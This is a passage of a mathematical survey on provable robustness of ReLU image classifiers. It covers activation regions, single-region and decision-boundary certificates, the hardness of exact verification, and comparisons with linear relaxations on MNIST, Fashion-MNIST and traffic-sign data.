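# Linear Regions and Provable Robustness in ReLU Networks

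## Background: adversarial perturbations, certificates and piecewise linear networks

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function $\sigma(t)=\max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative numbers to zero. Neural networks that apply it between their layers are among the most common in machine learning. Such a network divides its input space into polytopes (regions with flat sides). On each polytope, it computes an affine function (a linear map plus a constant).

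This geometry matters because neural classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are changes to an image that a person would hardly notice but that can make the network assign the wrong class, possibly with high confidence. Researchers have proposed many defences, but later attacks broke many of them. This led to interest in proving that no attack can succeed within a certain radius of a given input.

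### The robustness radius

Take a classifier with $K$ scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ that predicts the class with the highest score, and an input $x$ on which class $c$ wins. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write the robustness of $f$ at $x$ as an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathbb{R}^d}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{l\neq c} f_l(x+\delta)\ \ge\ f_c(x+\delta),\qquad x+\delta\in C.$$

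The set $C$ contains the valid inputs, and is the unit cube for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimal value is the robustness radius, the length of the smallest change that brings another class's score level with the original class's score. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) calls the same quantity pointwise robustness and defines it as the infimum of the distances at which the label differs. The two definitions treat ties differently, which rarely matters.

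The subscript $p$ says how to measure length. Three choices dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

An $l_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ lets an attacker change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$ at once, while an attacker with an $l_1$ budget can use all of it on one pixel. Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. On an image of 784 pixels, a shift of 0.1 in every pixel has $l_\infty$ norm 0.1, $l_2$ norm 2.8 and $l_1$ norm 78.4.

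Each $l_p$ norm has a dual norm $l_q$, with $\frac1p+\frac1q=1$. The $l_2$ norm is its own dual, and $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ are dual to each other. The dual norm enters through Hölder's inequality,

$$|\langle w,\delta\rangle|\ \le\ \|w\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p,$$

which caps how far a perturbation of a given size can move the linear function with weights $w$.

### The distance to a hyperplane

Let $H$ be the hyperplane of points $z$ with $\langle w,z\rangle+b=0$. A perturbation $\delta$ carries $x$ onto $H$ exactly when $\langle w,\delta\rangle=-(\langle w,x\rangle+b)$. Put this into Hölder's inequality and divide by $\|w\|_q$: any such $\delta$ has length at least $|\langle w,x\rangle+b|/\|w\|_q$. Some perturbation also attains this length. For $p=2$ it runs along $w$. For $p=\infty$ it moves every coordinate by the same amount, with signs taken from $w$, and for $p=1$ it changes only the coordinate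 where $|w_i|$ is largest. So

$$\operatorname{dist}_p(x,H)=\frac{|\langle w,x\rangle+b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

(Readers who check the proof in Croce and colleagues should know that its last steps print $\|w\|_p$ where $\|w\|_q$ is meant. The lemma itself is correct.)

For example, for the line $3z_1+4z_2=0$ and the point $(2,1)$, the numerator is $|3\cdot 2+4\cdot 1|=10$. The $l_2$ distance is $10/5=2$, the $l_\infty$ distance is $10/7\approx1.43$, and the $l_1$ distance is $10/4=2.5$.

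The exact radius of a linear classifier $f(x)=Wx+b$ follows at once. A rival class $s$ catches up with $c$ on a half-space whose edge is the hyperplane $\langle w_c-w_s,z\rangle+b_c-b_s=0$, where $w_s$ is the row of $W$ for class $s$. At $z=x$ the left-hand side is the lead $f_c(x)-f_s(x)$, which is positive because $c$ wins. There are $K-1$ rivals, and the nearest edge decides:

$$\text{radius}=\min_{s\neq c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\|w_c-w_s\|_q}.$$

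The formula assumes that every point of $\mathbb{R}^d$ is a valid input. If inputs must stay in a box, the closed form no longer applies in general, but the problem is still convex and easy to solve. Region-based certificates for ReLU networks apply the same formula to a function that is only piecewise linear.

### Why a ReLU network is affine piece by piece

Write $f^{(k)}$ for the values that enter the units of layer $k$ before the ReLU acts (the pre-activations), so that $f^{(1)}(x)=W^{(1)}x+b^{(1)}$ and $f^{(k)}(x)=W^{(k)}\sigma(f^{(k-1)}(x))+b^{(k)}$. Run one input $x$ through the network and note for each hidden unit whether its pre-activation is positive (on) or not (off). This record is the activation pattern. With the pattern fixed, the ReLU in layer $l$ does the same thing as multiplication by a diagonal matrix $\Sigma^{(l)}$ with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit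 that is off. All the layers are now affine, and they multiply out:

$$f^{(k)}(z)=V^{(k)}z+a^{(k)},\qquad V^{(k)}=W^{(k)}\Sigma^{(k-1)}W^{(k-1)}\cdots\Sigma^{(1)}W^{(1)}.$$

The vector $a^{(k)}$ collects the biases after the later layers have acted on them. The expression holds for every hidden or output unit and for every input $z$ with the same pattern as $x$. According to Croce and colleagues, computing it takes little more work than an ordinary forward pass.

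Which inputs share the pattern? Those at which every pre-activation keeps its sign. For unit $i$ of layer $l$ the condition is

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(f^{(l)}_i(x)\big)\,\big(\langle V^{(l)}_i,z\rangle+a^{(l)}_i\big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

which is a half-space. It may look circular to use $V^{(l)}$ here, since $V^{(l)}$ itself depends on the pattern, but the layers settle it in order. First-layer pre-activations are affine everywhere; once their signs hold, the second-layer ones are affine too, and so on up. A network with $N$ hidden units therefore gives $N$ half-spaces, and their intersection is the linear region of $x$.

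Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network small enough to check by hand. It has inputs $(x,y)$, two hidden layers of three units and no biases. With $h_i$ for the outputs of the first layer, $u_i$ for those of the second and $f$ for the final output, it computes

$$\begin{aligned}&h_1=\sigma(x),\quad h_2=\sigma(y),\quad h_3=\sigma(-y),\\&u_1=\sigma(h_2-h_1-h_3),\quad u_2=\sigma(h_2),\quad u_3=\sigma(h_3),\\&f=u_1-u_2+u_3.\end{aligned}$$

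In the pattern where the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off, the first-layer conditions are $x>0$, $y>0$ and $-y\le0$. The first layer then outputs $(x,y,0)$, so the second-layer conditions are $y-x>0$, $y>0$ and $0\le0$. Only $x>0$ and $y>x$ are needed to define the region, and the last condition, $0\le0$, defines no hyperplane. On this wedge the network computes $(y-x)-y=-x$.

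The same network shows why the term "linear region" needs care. It has five full-dimensional activation regions (and two more patterns that occur only on rays) but computes three different affine functions: $0$, $-x$ and $-y$. Three of the five regions share the function $-y$, and their union is a 225-degree wedge, which is not convex.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, point out that researchers often conflate activation regions with maximal connected regions of constant slope. Activation regions are always convex, but maximal connected regions of constant slope need not be. Several activation regions can merge into one when every neuron in a layer is inactive, or when the weights happen to give neighbouring regions the same slope. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for generic weights, most activation regions have distinct slopes, so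 the two counts are usually close. Stargalla and colleagues list six non-equivalent definitions of a linear region in use.

From here on, "linear region" means the activation region, because that is what the half-spaces describe. This choice is safe for certification but can underestimate how far the function stays linear. At the point $(1,-0.1)$ in the example, the nearest edge of the activation region is the line $y=0$, at distance 0.1, but the function's slope does not change until the line $y=x$, at $l_\infty$ distance 0.55.

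In this example, the first unit of the second layer switches where $y=\max(0,x)$, a line with a kink at $x=0$. Hanin and Rolnick call such surfaces bent hyperplanes. A deeper unit's switching surface is flat inside each region formed by the earlier layers and can bend only where it meets the switching surface of an earlier unit. The hyperplanes computed at an input are therefore the true switching surfaces only inside that input's region.

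### Lower bounds, upper bounds and verifiers

For a ReLU network the problem that defines the radius is typically non-convex, so most methods bound the radius from one side.

An attack searches for an input near $x$ that the network classifies differently from $x$. If it finds one at distance $r_U$, the robustness radius is at most $r_U$, but it may be much smaller because the attack may not have found the nearest such input. If the attack finds nothing, no bound follows. A certificate is a proven lower bound $r_L$ on the robustness radius, so every input closer than $r_L$ has the same class as $x$. One can get such a bound from the distances to the hyperplanes around $x$, or from a linear relaxation that replaces the ReLUs with linear inequalities.

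A verifier is a tool that produces these proofs, and it is sound if it never certifies a false claim. A sound verifier is also complete if, for any given radius $\epsilon$, it returns either a proof that no input within $\epsilon$ changes the class or an input that does. Calling a complete verifier repeatedly while bisecting on $\epsilon$ finds the robust radius to any desired accuracy. An incomplete verifier returns a valid lower bound on this radius, but the bound may be loose, so an input may be robust at $\epsilon$ even if the verifier fails to certify it.

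In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built an early complete verifier by extending the simplex method for linear programs with rules for ReLUs. They used it on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) note that verifying a single input to a network of this size could take a few hours. Their incomplete method was more than 10,000 times faster on small networks, but its bounds were a third to a half of the exact radius.

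### Why the exact radius is hard to compute

Part of this computation is unavoidable in the worst case. Katz and colleagues stated that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given set drives a ReLU network to a given set of outputs. Informally, a solution is quick to check, but a fast general method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that seem intractable. Their argument encodes 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause of three literals (variables or their negations) contains a true literal.

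In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in this proof. One flaw is in the step meant to force real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. The test as printed also accepts an input of $\frac12$, and when every input is $\frac12$, every clause counts as satisfied, whatever the formula.

A cleaner encoding appears in Soltanalian (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. Each variable becomes an input in $[0,1]$. A literal has the value $\ell=x_i$, or $\ell=1-x_i$ if it is negated. Each clause gets four hidden units in a single layer:

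- three units $\mathrm{ReLU}(\ell_j-\tfrac12)$, one per literal, with output weight $\tfrac23$;
- one unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac{\ell_1+\ell_2+\ell_3}{3}-\tfrac13)$ with output weight $-1$.

With 0/1 inputs, the clause contributes $\frac k3-\frac{k-1}3=\frac13$ if $k\ge1$ of its literals are true, and 0 if none are. Soltanalian proves that rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so for $m$ clauses the maximum over the box is $\frac13$ times the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy. Setting every input to $\frac12$, which breaks the older construction, gives an output of only $-\frac m6$ here.

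This can be restated as a robustness question. The box is the $l_\infty$ ball of radius $\frac12$ around the all-halves point. Let a second class have the constant score $\frac m3-\frac16$. The second class has the higher score at the centre, and the first can exceed it somewhere in the ball exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast complete verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Finding an adversarial input is thus the NP side of the problem, and proving that none exists is the coNP side. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness questions in the $l_\infty$ norm are coNP-complete. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that verification is coNP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, for every input set that contains an open set, so replacing the box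 with another such set does not remove the hardness. Approximation is also hard, at least in the $l_1$ norm: Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ of the true radius for a network with $n$ neurons.

The difficulty lies in choosing the activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the question of Katz and colleagues becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange therefore show that the problem is polynomial for any fixed number of ReLU units. But $n$ units allow up to $2^n$ patterns. In low dimension far fewer occur. One hidden layer of $m$ units in general position cuts $d$-dimensional space into about $m^d/d!$ regions when $m$ is much larger than $d$. Enumerating them is feasible for two inputs but not for 784. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment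 and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that naive enumeration, which has the input dimension in the exponent of its running time, is essentially optimal for basic verification questions, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (the conjecture that 3-SAT has no subexponential algorithm).

All of these are worst-case statements about networks that someone may have built to be difficult. Soltanalian shows that the hardness does not, in general, depend on coincidences among the weights that a little noise would destroy. Unless randomized algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even after small Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias. He does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. For some inputs to trained networks, computing the exact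 radius takes little computation because the nearest decision hyperplane lies inside the region.

### How to read robust test error

Papers on certified training usually report the robust test error at one threshold $\epsilon$, which is the share of test inputs that the network either misclassifies or can be made to misclassify by a perturbation of norm at most $\epsilon$. Since the exact error is usually too hard to compute, they give a lower and an upper bound. An attack gives the lower bound on the error because it bounds the radius from above, and a verifier gives the upper bound because it bounds the radius from below.

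Suppose a network misclassifies 20 of 1,000 test inputs, an attack succeeds on 80 others, and a verifier certifies 700 of the rest. The certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and proven robust, is 70%. The robust test error is between 10% and 30%, because it is unknown whether the network is robust on the remaining 200 inputs. A stronger attack can only raise the lower bound, and a better verifier can only lower the upper bound.

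A low lower bound on its own may only mean that the attack was weak, and a high upper bound may reflect either a fragile network or a robust one that the verifier cannot certify. Croce and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples. Used alone, it often produced models with vacuous upper bounds, so the verifier could prove essentially nothing about them.

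## A certificate from a single linear region

Inside the linear region of an input $x$, a ReLU network is an affine classifier, and the exact radius of an affine classifier has a closed form. Beyond the edge of the region, a different affine function applies. A certificate from a single region therefore requires comparing the distance from $x$ to the edge with the distance from $x$ to the decision hyperplane of the region's affine function.

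### The two distances

On the region of $x$, unit $j$ of layer $l$ has the pre-activation $\langle V^{(l)}_j,z\rangle+a^{(l)}_j$, and the unit switches where this expression is zero. The region distance $d_B$ is the smallest distance from $x$ to any of these hyperplanes, one for each of the $N$ hidden units:

$$d_B(x)=\min_{l,\,j}\ \frac{\big|\langle V^{(l)}_j,x\rangle+a^{(l)}_j\big|}{\|V^{(l)}_j\|_q}.$$

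The numerator is the size of the unit's pre-activation at $x$, which a forward pass computes. The row $V^{(l)}_j$ is the gradient of that pre-activation with respect to the input. So a unit is close to switching if its pre-activation is small compared with the rate at which a perturbation can change it.

The local decision distance $d_D$ applies the radius formula for linear classifiers to the output layer, which has the index $L+1$ in a network with $L$ hidden layers:

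$$d_D(x)=\min_{s\neq c}\ \frac{f_c(x)-f_s(x)}{\|V^{(L+1)}_c-V^{(L+1)}_s\|_q}.$$

If a denominator is zero, the corresponding pre-activation or lead is constant on the region. There is no hyperplane to reach, so the minimum omits that term.

### The theorem and its proof

Croce and colleagues prove two statements about the robustness radius $r(x)$:

1. If $d_B(x)\le d_D(x)$, then $r(x)\ge d_B(x)$.
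2. If $d_D(x)\le d_B(x)$, then $r(x)=d_D(x)$.

The proof needs three steps.

*Every input at distance less than $d_B(x)$ from $x$ lies in the region.* If $\|z-x\|_p<d_B(x)$, then $z$ is closer to $x$ than any of the $N$ hyperplanes is. None of the affine expressions changes sign between $x$ and $z$, so $z$ satisfies all $N$ conditions that define the region.

Inside the region, the network equals its affine function, so another class can tie with $c$ only on one of that function's decision hyperplanes. The nearest of these is at distance $d_D$ from $x$. Any input closer to $x$ than both $d_B$ and $d_D$ therefore keeps the class $c$, so $r(x)\ge\min(d_B(x),d_D(x))$. This proves the first statement and half of the second.

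Let $z^*$ be the point closest to $x$ on the nearest decision hyperplane, at distance $d_D$. If $d_D\le d_B$, then $z^*$ lies in the region or on its edge. The network is continuous, so the affine function gives the correct scores on the edge as well. A rival therefore ties with $c$ at $z^*$ in the network itself, and $r(x)\le d_D(x)$.

Only the last step uses the condition $d_D\le d_B$, and only to ensure that the affine function and the network agree at $z^*$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem also assumes that $x$ is not on a boundary between regions; if it is, $d_B=0$ and the certificate is valid but useless.

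The second case takes little computation, although computing the radius is NP-hard in general. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) describes this contrast algebraically, using the Euclidean distance degree of a surface. The degree counts the critical points of the distance from a typical point to the surface, so it measures the number of candidates to check when searching for the nearest point. On one activation region the decision boundary is flat and the degree is 1, so all the difficulty of the general problem comes from how the regions fit together.

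At a misclassified input, the theorem as stated would certify that the network keeps predicting the wrong class within some ball, which is not what a user wants. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, therefore measure the lead of the *correct* class. Their $d_D$ is negative at a misclassified input, and they set the radius there to 0.

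### Why redundant hyperplanes do no harm

The formula for $d_B$ runs over all $N$ hidden units, although many of their hyperplanes may never touch the region. If such a hyperplane passed closer to $x$ than the region's edge does, the certificate would be needlessly small.

A redundant hyperplane, meaning one that does not touch the region, is never the closest to $x$. The straight line from $x$ to the nearest point of such a hyperplane must first leave the region through another hyperplane, which is therefore closer. The same reasoning applies to a hyperplane that contains a side of the region but whose nearest point to $x$ lies beyond the end of that side. The smallest of the $N$ distances is therefore always the distance to a point on the region's boundary.

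The condition $y>0$ was redundant for the wedge $x>0$, $y>x$ in the network of Stargalla and colleagues. The point $(1,3)$ is 3 away from the line $y=0$ but only 1 away from the edge $x=0$.

As Jordan and colleagues point out, to find $d_B$ for a single polytope it is enough to project the input onto the hyperplanes that contain the polytope's facets (its flat sides). Each projection takes one division, whereas projecting onto a facet itself requires solving a convex program. The hyperplanes computed for deeper layers are true switching surfaces only inside the region, but this doesn't affect the result because the parts outside never determine $d_B$.

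No similar protection exists for $d_D$. When $d_D>d_B$, the network may never realize the nearest decision hyperplane, in which case $d_D$ can be too large or too small.

### Three inputs to a small network

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and the score

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+1.$$

It predicts one class where $g>0$ and the other where $g<0$. The hidden pre-activations are simply $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the linear regions are the four quadrants:

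| | $x_1<0$ | $x_1>0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2>0$ | $g=1-2x_2$ | $g=x_1-2x_2+1$ |
| $x_2<0$ | $g=1$ | $g=x_1+1$ |

The decision boundary runs along the horizontal line $x_2=\frac12$ on the left, bends at $(0,\frac12)$, and rises to the right along $x_2=\frac{x_1+1}{2}$. All distances below are in $l_2$.

The point $A=(3,1)$ is 3 and 1 away from the edges of the upper right quadrant, so $d_B=1$. The score at $A$ is 2 and the gradient $(1,-2)$ has length $\sqrt5$, so $d_D=2/\sqrt5\approx0.894$. Because $d_D<d_B$, the radius is exactly $d_D$. The nearest point on the decision boundary is $(2.6,\,1.8)$, which is inside the quadrant.

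At **B = (0.5, 0.2)**, $d_B=0.2$ and $d_D=1.1/\sqrt5\approx0.492$, so the theorem certifies a radius of 0.2. The true radius is 0.492. It equals $d_D$ here because the nearest point on the decision hyperplane, $(0.28,\,0.64)$, lies in the same quadrant as B, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The certificate is small because B is close to the edge $x_2=0$. Crossing that edge is harmless, since the score below it is $x_1+1$, which is higher than the score at B for any input near the crossing. But $d_B$ depends only on where units switch, regardless of whether the switch is harmful.

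The point **C = (0.2, −0.1)** is in the lower right quadrant, where the gradient is $(1,0)$. The score at C is 1.2, so $d_D=1.2$, and the region distance is $d_B=0.1$. The true radius is $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.6^2}\approx0.632$, the distance to the bend at $(0,\frac12)$. The affine function at C puts the decision hyperplane at $x_1=-1$. No decision boundary exists there, because the unit for $x_1$ switches off at $x_1=0$ and the score stops falling. The unit for $x_2$ is off at C and so contributes nothing to the gradient, but it switches on 0.1 above C.

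Croce and Hein call $d_D$ just an approximation of the distance to the true decision surface when the projection falls outside the region. The approximation can overestimate this distance, which makes it unsafe as a certificate. At C, $d_D$ is almost twice the true radius.

### Pixels that must stay between 0 and 1

The nearest point of a hyperplane may lie outside the box $[0,1]^d$ of valid images. The distance that counts is then

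$$\min_z\ \|z-x\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle w,z\rangle+b=0,\ \ z\in[0,1]^d,$$

which is at least as large as the unconstrained distance. The theorem survives the change, because the box is convex: the straight line from $x$ to any valid image consists of valid images, so it can leave the region only at a valid point of some hyperplane. A hyperplane that misses the box altogether no longer matters.

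Croce and colleagues note that the dual of this convex problem has only one variable. In $l_2$, we can picture every pixel moving towards the hyperplane at a speed proportional to its weight $w_i$. Each pixel stops if it reaches 0 or 1, and the others continue until the point reaches the hyperplane. For $x=(0.9,\,0.5)$ and the line $z_1+z_2=1.8$, the nearest point without the box constraint is $(1.1,\,0.7)$, at distance 0.283. With the constraint, the first coordinate stops at 1 and the second continues to 0.8, which increases the distance by 12% to 0.316.

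Fast algorithms for the box-constrained problem already existed. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) used a linear approximation of the classifier to generate adversarial images that respect the box, in time $O(d\log d)$. Croce and colleagues use such solvers to compute lower bounds. They sort the hyperplanes by unconstrained distance, solve the constrained problems in that order, and stop as soon as the smallest constrained distance found is below the next unconstrained one. This typically leaves only a very small fraction of the problems to solve.

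The box constraints raise the lower bounds by 20% on average. A larger $d_B$ can also move an input from the first case of the theorem to the second, which gives the exact radius instead of a lower bound.

### The radius of constant gradient

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, arrived at the same distance concurrently and for another purpose. Practitioners often explain a prediction by its gradient, which indicates how strongly each pixel affects the score. Such an explanation is of little use if the gradient is quite different a tiny step away. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the largest ball around $x$ on which the gradient provably does not change:

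$$\hat\epsilon_{x,p}=\max\{\epsilon\ge0:\ B_{\epsilon,p}(x)\subseteq S(x)\},$$

where $B_{\epsilon,p}(x)$ is the $l_p$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ and $S(x)$ is the linear region of $x$. The ball is a stable region in the sense that the activation pattern is constant on it. For $p=2$ they derive

$$\hat\epsilon_{x,2}=\min_{l,\,j}\ \frac{|f^{(l)}_j(x)|}{\|\nabla_x f^{(l)}_j(x)\|_2},$$

which is $d_B$ in $l_2$ with the rows $V^{(l)}_j$ written as gradients.

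For $p=1$, they test the corners of the $l_1$ ball. In $D$ dimensions there are only $2D$ corners, the points $x\pm\epsilon e_i$ that change a single coordinate by $\epsilon$. Every point of the ball is a weighted average of the corners, and the region is convex, so the whole ball lies in the region if all $2D$ corners do. Checking a corner means running it through the network and comparing its activation pattern with that of $x$. A binary search over $\epsilon$ then finds the radius, to within $10^{-7}$ in their experiments.

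The corner test is also valid for the $l_\infty$ ball, but that ball has $2^D$ corners, and $2^{784}$ forward passes are infeasible. The quantity can still be computed with the dual-norm formula of Croce and colleagues, which covers every $p$, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. For $l_\infty$, the formula divides each pre-activation by the $l_1$ norm of its gradient, without checking any corners.

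Computing all the gradients takes the most computation, since backpropagation would need one pass per hidden unit. Lee and colleagues instead freeze the activation pattern, which makes the network linear, and feed it the zero vector and the $D$ unit vectors in parallel. Subtracting each hidden unit's value at the zero vector from its value at a unit vector gives its derivative with respect to the corresponding input. Even so, for colour images of $299\times299$ pixels, which have about 270,000 input values, they found the certificates impractical to compute without a cluster of GPUs.

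A stable gradient is not a stable label. At A, the gradient is constant up to distance 1, but the label changes at 0.894. At B, the gradient changes at 0.2, and the label holds until 0.492. A large, perfectly stable gradient even helps an attacker, who can follow it in a straight line to the decision boundary. The difference shows in practice as well. On 1,024 photographs from the Caltech-256 data set, Lee and colleagues searched for perturbations of up to 8/256 per pixel that distort the gradient as much as possible. In an ordinarily trained network, only 42 of the distorted images changed their predicted label. (This does not make the other 982 robust, because the search was not trying to change the label.)

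*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) concerns hidden representations in which one entry is far larger than the rest. If that entry dominates, it makes the pre-activations large compared with the weights, which moves the representation away from every switching hyperplane of the layer. For any radius $\delta$, a large enough entry keeps a ball of radius $\delta$ around the input clear of all the hyperplanes in the layers that follow, even as the ball grows from layer to layer. This guarantees that the pattern in those layers stays the same, but a guarantee for the label would also need $d_D$.

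### The two certificates of Singla and Feizi

In *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks*, Singla and Feizi (2019) give two lower bounds on the $l_2$ radius. One of them, the *simplex certificate*, is $\min(d_B,d_D)$ and applies to fully connected networks of any depth. It is the same as the lower bound in Croce and colleagues' theorem, but Singla and Feizi do not identify the inputs at which it is exact.

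Singla and Feizi mainly add evidence of speed. Their algorithm collects all the hyperplanes during a single forward pass. For one of their larger networks on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, the certificate took 0.0037 seconds, compared with 0.732 seconds for Fast-Lin, the incomplete method of Weng and colleagues. For the largest network in the comparison, on the small colour images of CIFAR-10, the times were 0.0387 and 12.7 seconds. Fast-Lin was roughly 200 to 330 times slower, though its times come from earlier papers and so from different implementations. The comparison covers only running time, and a fast method may still give a much smaller bound.

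The *decision boundary certificate*, which applies to networks with one hidden layer, is not capped by $d_B$. Suppose the closest adversarial input $x'$ has activation pattern $\theta$, where $\theta_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. Then $x'$ lies on a decision hyperplane of the affine function for $\theta$, so the distance from $x$ to $x'$ is at least the distance from $x$ to that hyperplane, even if $x$ has a different pattern. Since $\theta$ is unknown in advance, the certificate takes the worst case over all patterns.

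There are $2^N$ of them, so Singla and Feizi simplify twice. They let each $\theta_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, and they replace the norm in the denominator by an upper bound that does not depend on $\theta$. Evaluated at $x$, the lead over a rival $s$ under pattern $\theta$ is

$$m_s(\theta)=b^{(2)}_c-b^{(2)}_s+\sum_i\theta_i\,\big(W^{(2)}_{ci}-W^{(2)}_{si}\big)\,f^{(1)}_i(x),$$

and the certificate is

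$$\min_{s\neq c}\ \frac{\min_{\theta\in[0,1]^N}|m_s(\theta)|}{\|W^{(2)}_c-W^{(2)}_s\|_2\,\|W^{(1)}\|_2}.$$

Here $\|W^{(1)}\|_2$ is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The lead is linear in $\theta$, so the inner minimum is easy to find. With more hidden layers, products of different $\theta$'s appear and the problem becomes hard, so the certificate only covers networks with one hidden layer.

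In the small network, the denominator is $\sqrt5\cdot1$. At A, the lead is $3\theta_1-2\theta_2+1$, which ranges from $-1$ to 4. Because this range includes zero, the certificate is 0. At B, the lead is $0.5\theta_1-0.4\theta_2+1$, with a minimum of 0.6. At C, it is $0.2\theta_1+0.2\theta_2+1$, with a minimum of 1.

| Input | Simplex certificate | Decision boundary certificate | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|
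| A | 0.894 | 0 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.268 | 0.492 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.632 |

Neither certificate is always better, but both are valid, so one can use the larger. Singla and Feizi trained a realistic network with 1,024 hidden units to separate the digits above 5 from those below 5, and the simplex certificate was clearly larger in all their examples. This is probably because 1,024 free values of $\theta_i$ make it easy to bring the lead close to zero, which already happens at A with two.

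### How much a single region gives away

In an ordinarily trained network, $d_B$ can be tiny. Lee and colleagues measured it for a four-layer MNIST network with 98% accuracy and found a median of 0.0006 in $l_2$ over the 10,000 test images, with a maximum of 0.0091. Croce and colleagues test robustness on MNIST at an $l_2$ radius of 0.3, more than thirty times that maximum.

A fairer test uses networks with wide regions. Croce and colleagues trained such networks with MMR, a penalty that pushes region edges and decision hyperplanes away from the training points, and compared their own certificate (box constraints included) with a linear relaxation that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. The relaxation covers a whole ball of inputs at once. Where a ReLU can be either on or off within the ball, it replaces the ReLU's graph with the smallest convex set that contains it. *From Approximation to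 Emergence* (2026) explains that the relaxed set must include every activation that a real input produces, though it may also include activations that no real input produces. If the original class has the highest score everywhere in the relaxed set, it therefore has the highest score everywhere in the ball.

The table gives average $l_2$ bounds for fully connected networks. The attack column gives an upper bound on the average radius. The last column gives the share of test images with $d_D\le d_B$, for which the single-region certificate is exact. Fashion-MNIST consists of small images of clothing, and the traffic sign images show German signs.

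| Data set, hidden layers | Single region | Wong–Kolter | Attack | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.20% |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 11.22% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 9.90% |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 99.97% |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 94.86% |

On MNIST with one hidden layer, the single region certifies less than a third of what the relaxation proves. The relaxation does better at inputs like B because it can certify past the point where a unit switches, and its bound loosens only by the uncertainty that the switch adds to the output. Croce and colleagues use the Wong–Kolter bound for their main results.

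On traffic signs with one hidden layer the two bounds agree to two decimals, and the last column explains why. For almost every image the decision hyperplane is closer than the edge of the region, so the single-region certificate is the true radius and no other method can beat it. The exact radii are in fact 0.59% larger on average than the Wong–Kolter bounds. (The text of the paper counts 12,596 exact cases among 12,630 images, which is 99.73%, so the printed 99.97% may be a slip.)

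Exact radii can also be used to evaluate an attack. Croce and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, then considered state of the art, on those 12,596 images. For 2,330 of them, the adversarial image it found was at least 10% farther from the original than the nearest one, and at worst it was 235% farther. The attack took 16,327 seconds, while the region-based computation took 1,701 seconds.

Exact cases are rare outside such networks. With ordinary training, their share on traffic signs falls to 1.12% with one hidden layer and 0.14% with ten. For convolutional networks, it is at most 0.09% on any of the three data sets, even with MMR. Checking up to five neighbouring regions as well helps only a little. On MNIST with one hidden layer, it raises the average bound from 0.22 to 0.29.

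## Output margins, Lipschitz constants and distance to the decision boundary

A single-region certificate cannot exceed the distance at which the first unit switches, even if the switch does not change the predicted class. A Lipschitz certificate can extend past that distance because it needs only the predicted class's lead and a bound on how fast that lead can shrink as the input moves.

### Three quantities called a margin

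The word "margin" can refer to three different quantities. The output margin is the predicted class's score minus the runner-up's score. The local decision distance $d_D$ and the robustness radius $r$ are both measured in input space, but only $r$ is the true distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently.

A large output margin does not by itself guarantee a large radius, because the margin depends on the scale of the output layer. Multiplying that layer's weights and biases by 10 makes every output margin ten times larger but changes no prediction, so the radius stays the same. $d_D$ also stays the same, because the factor cancels between its numerator and denominator.

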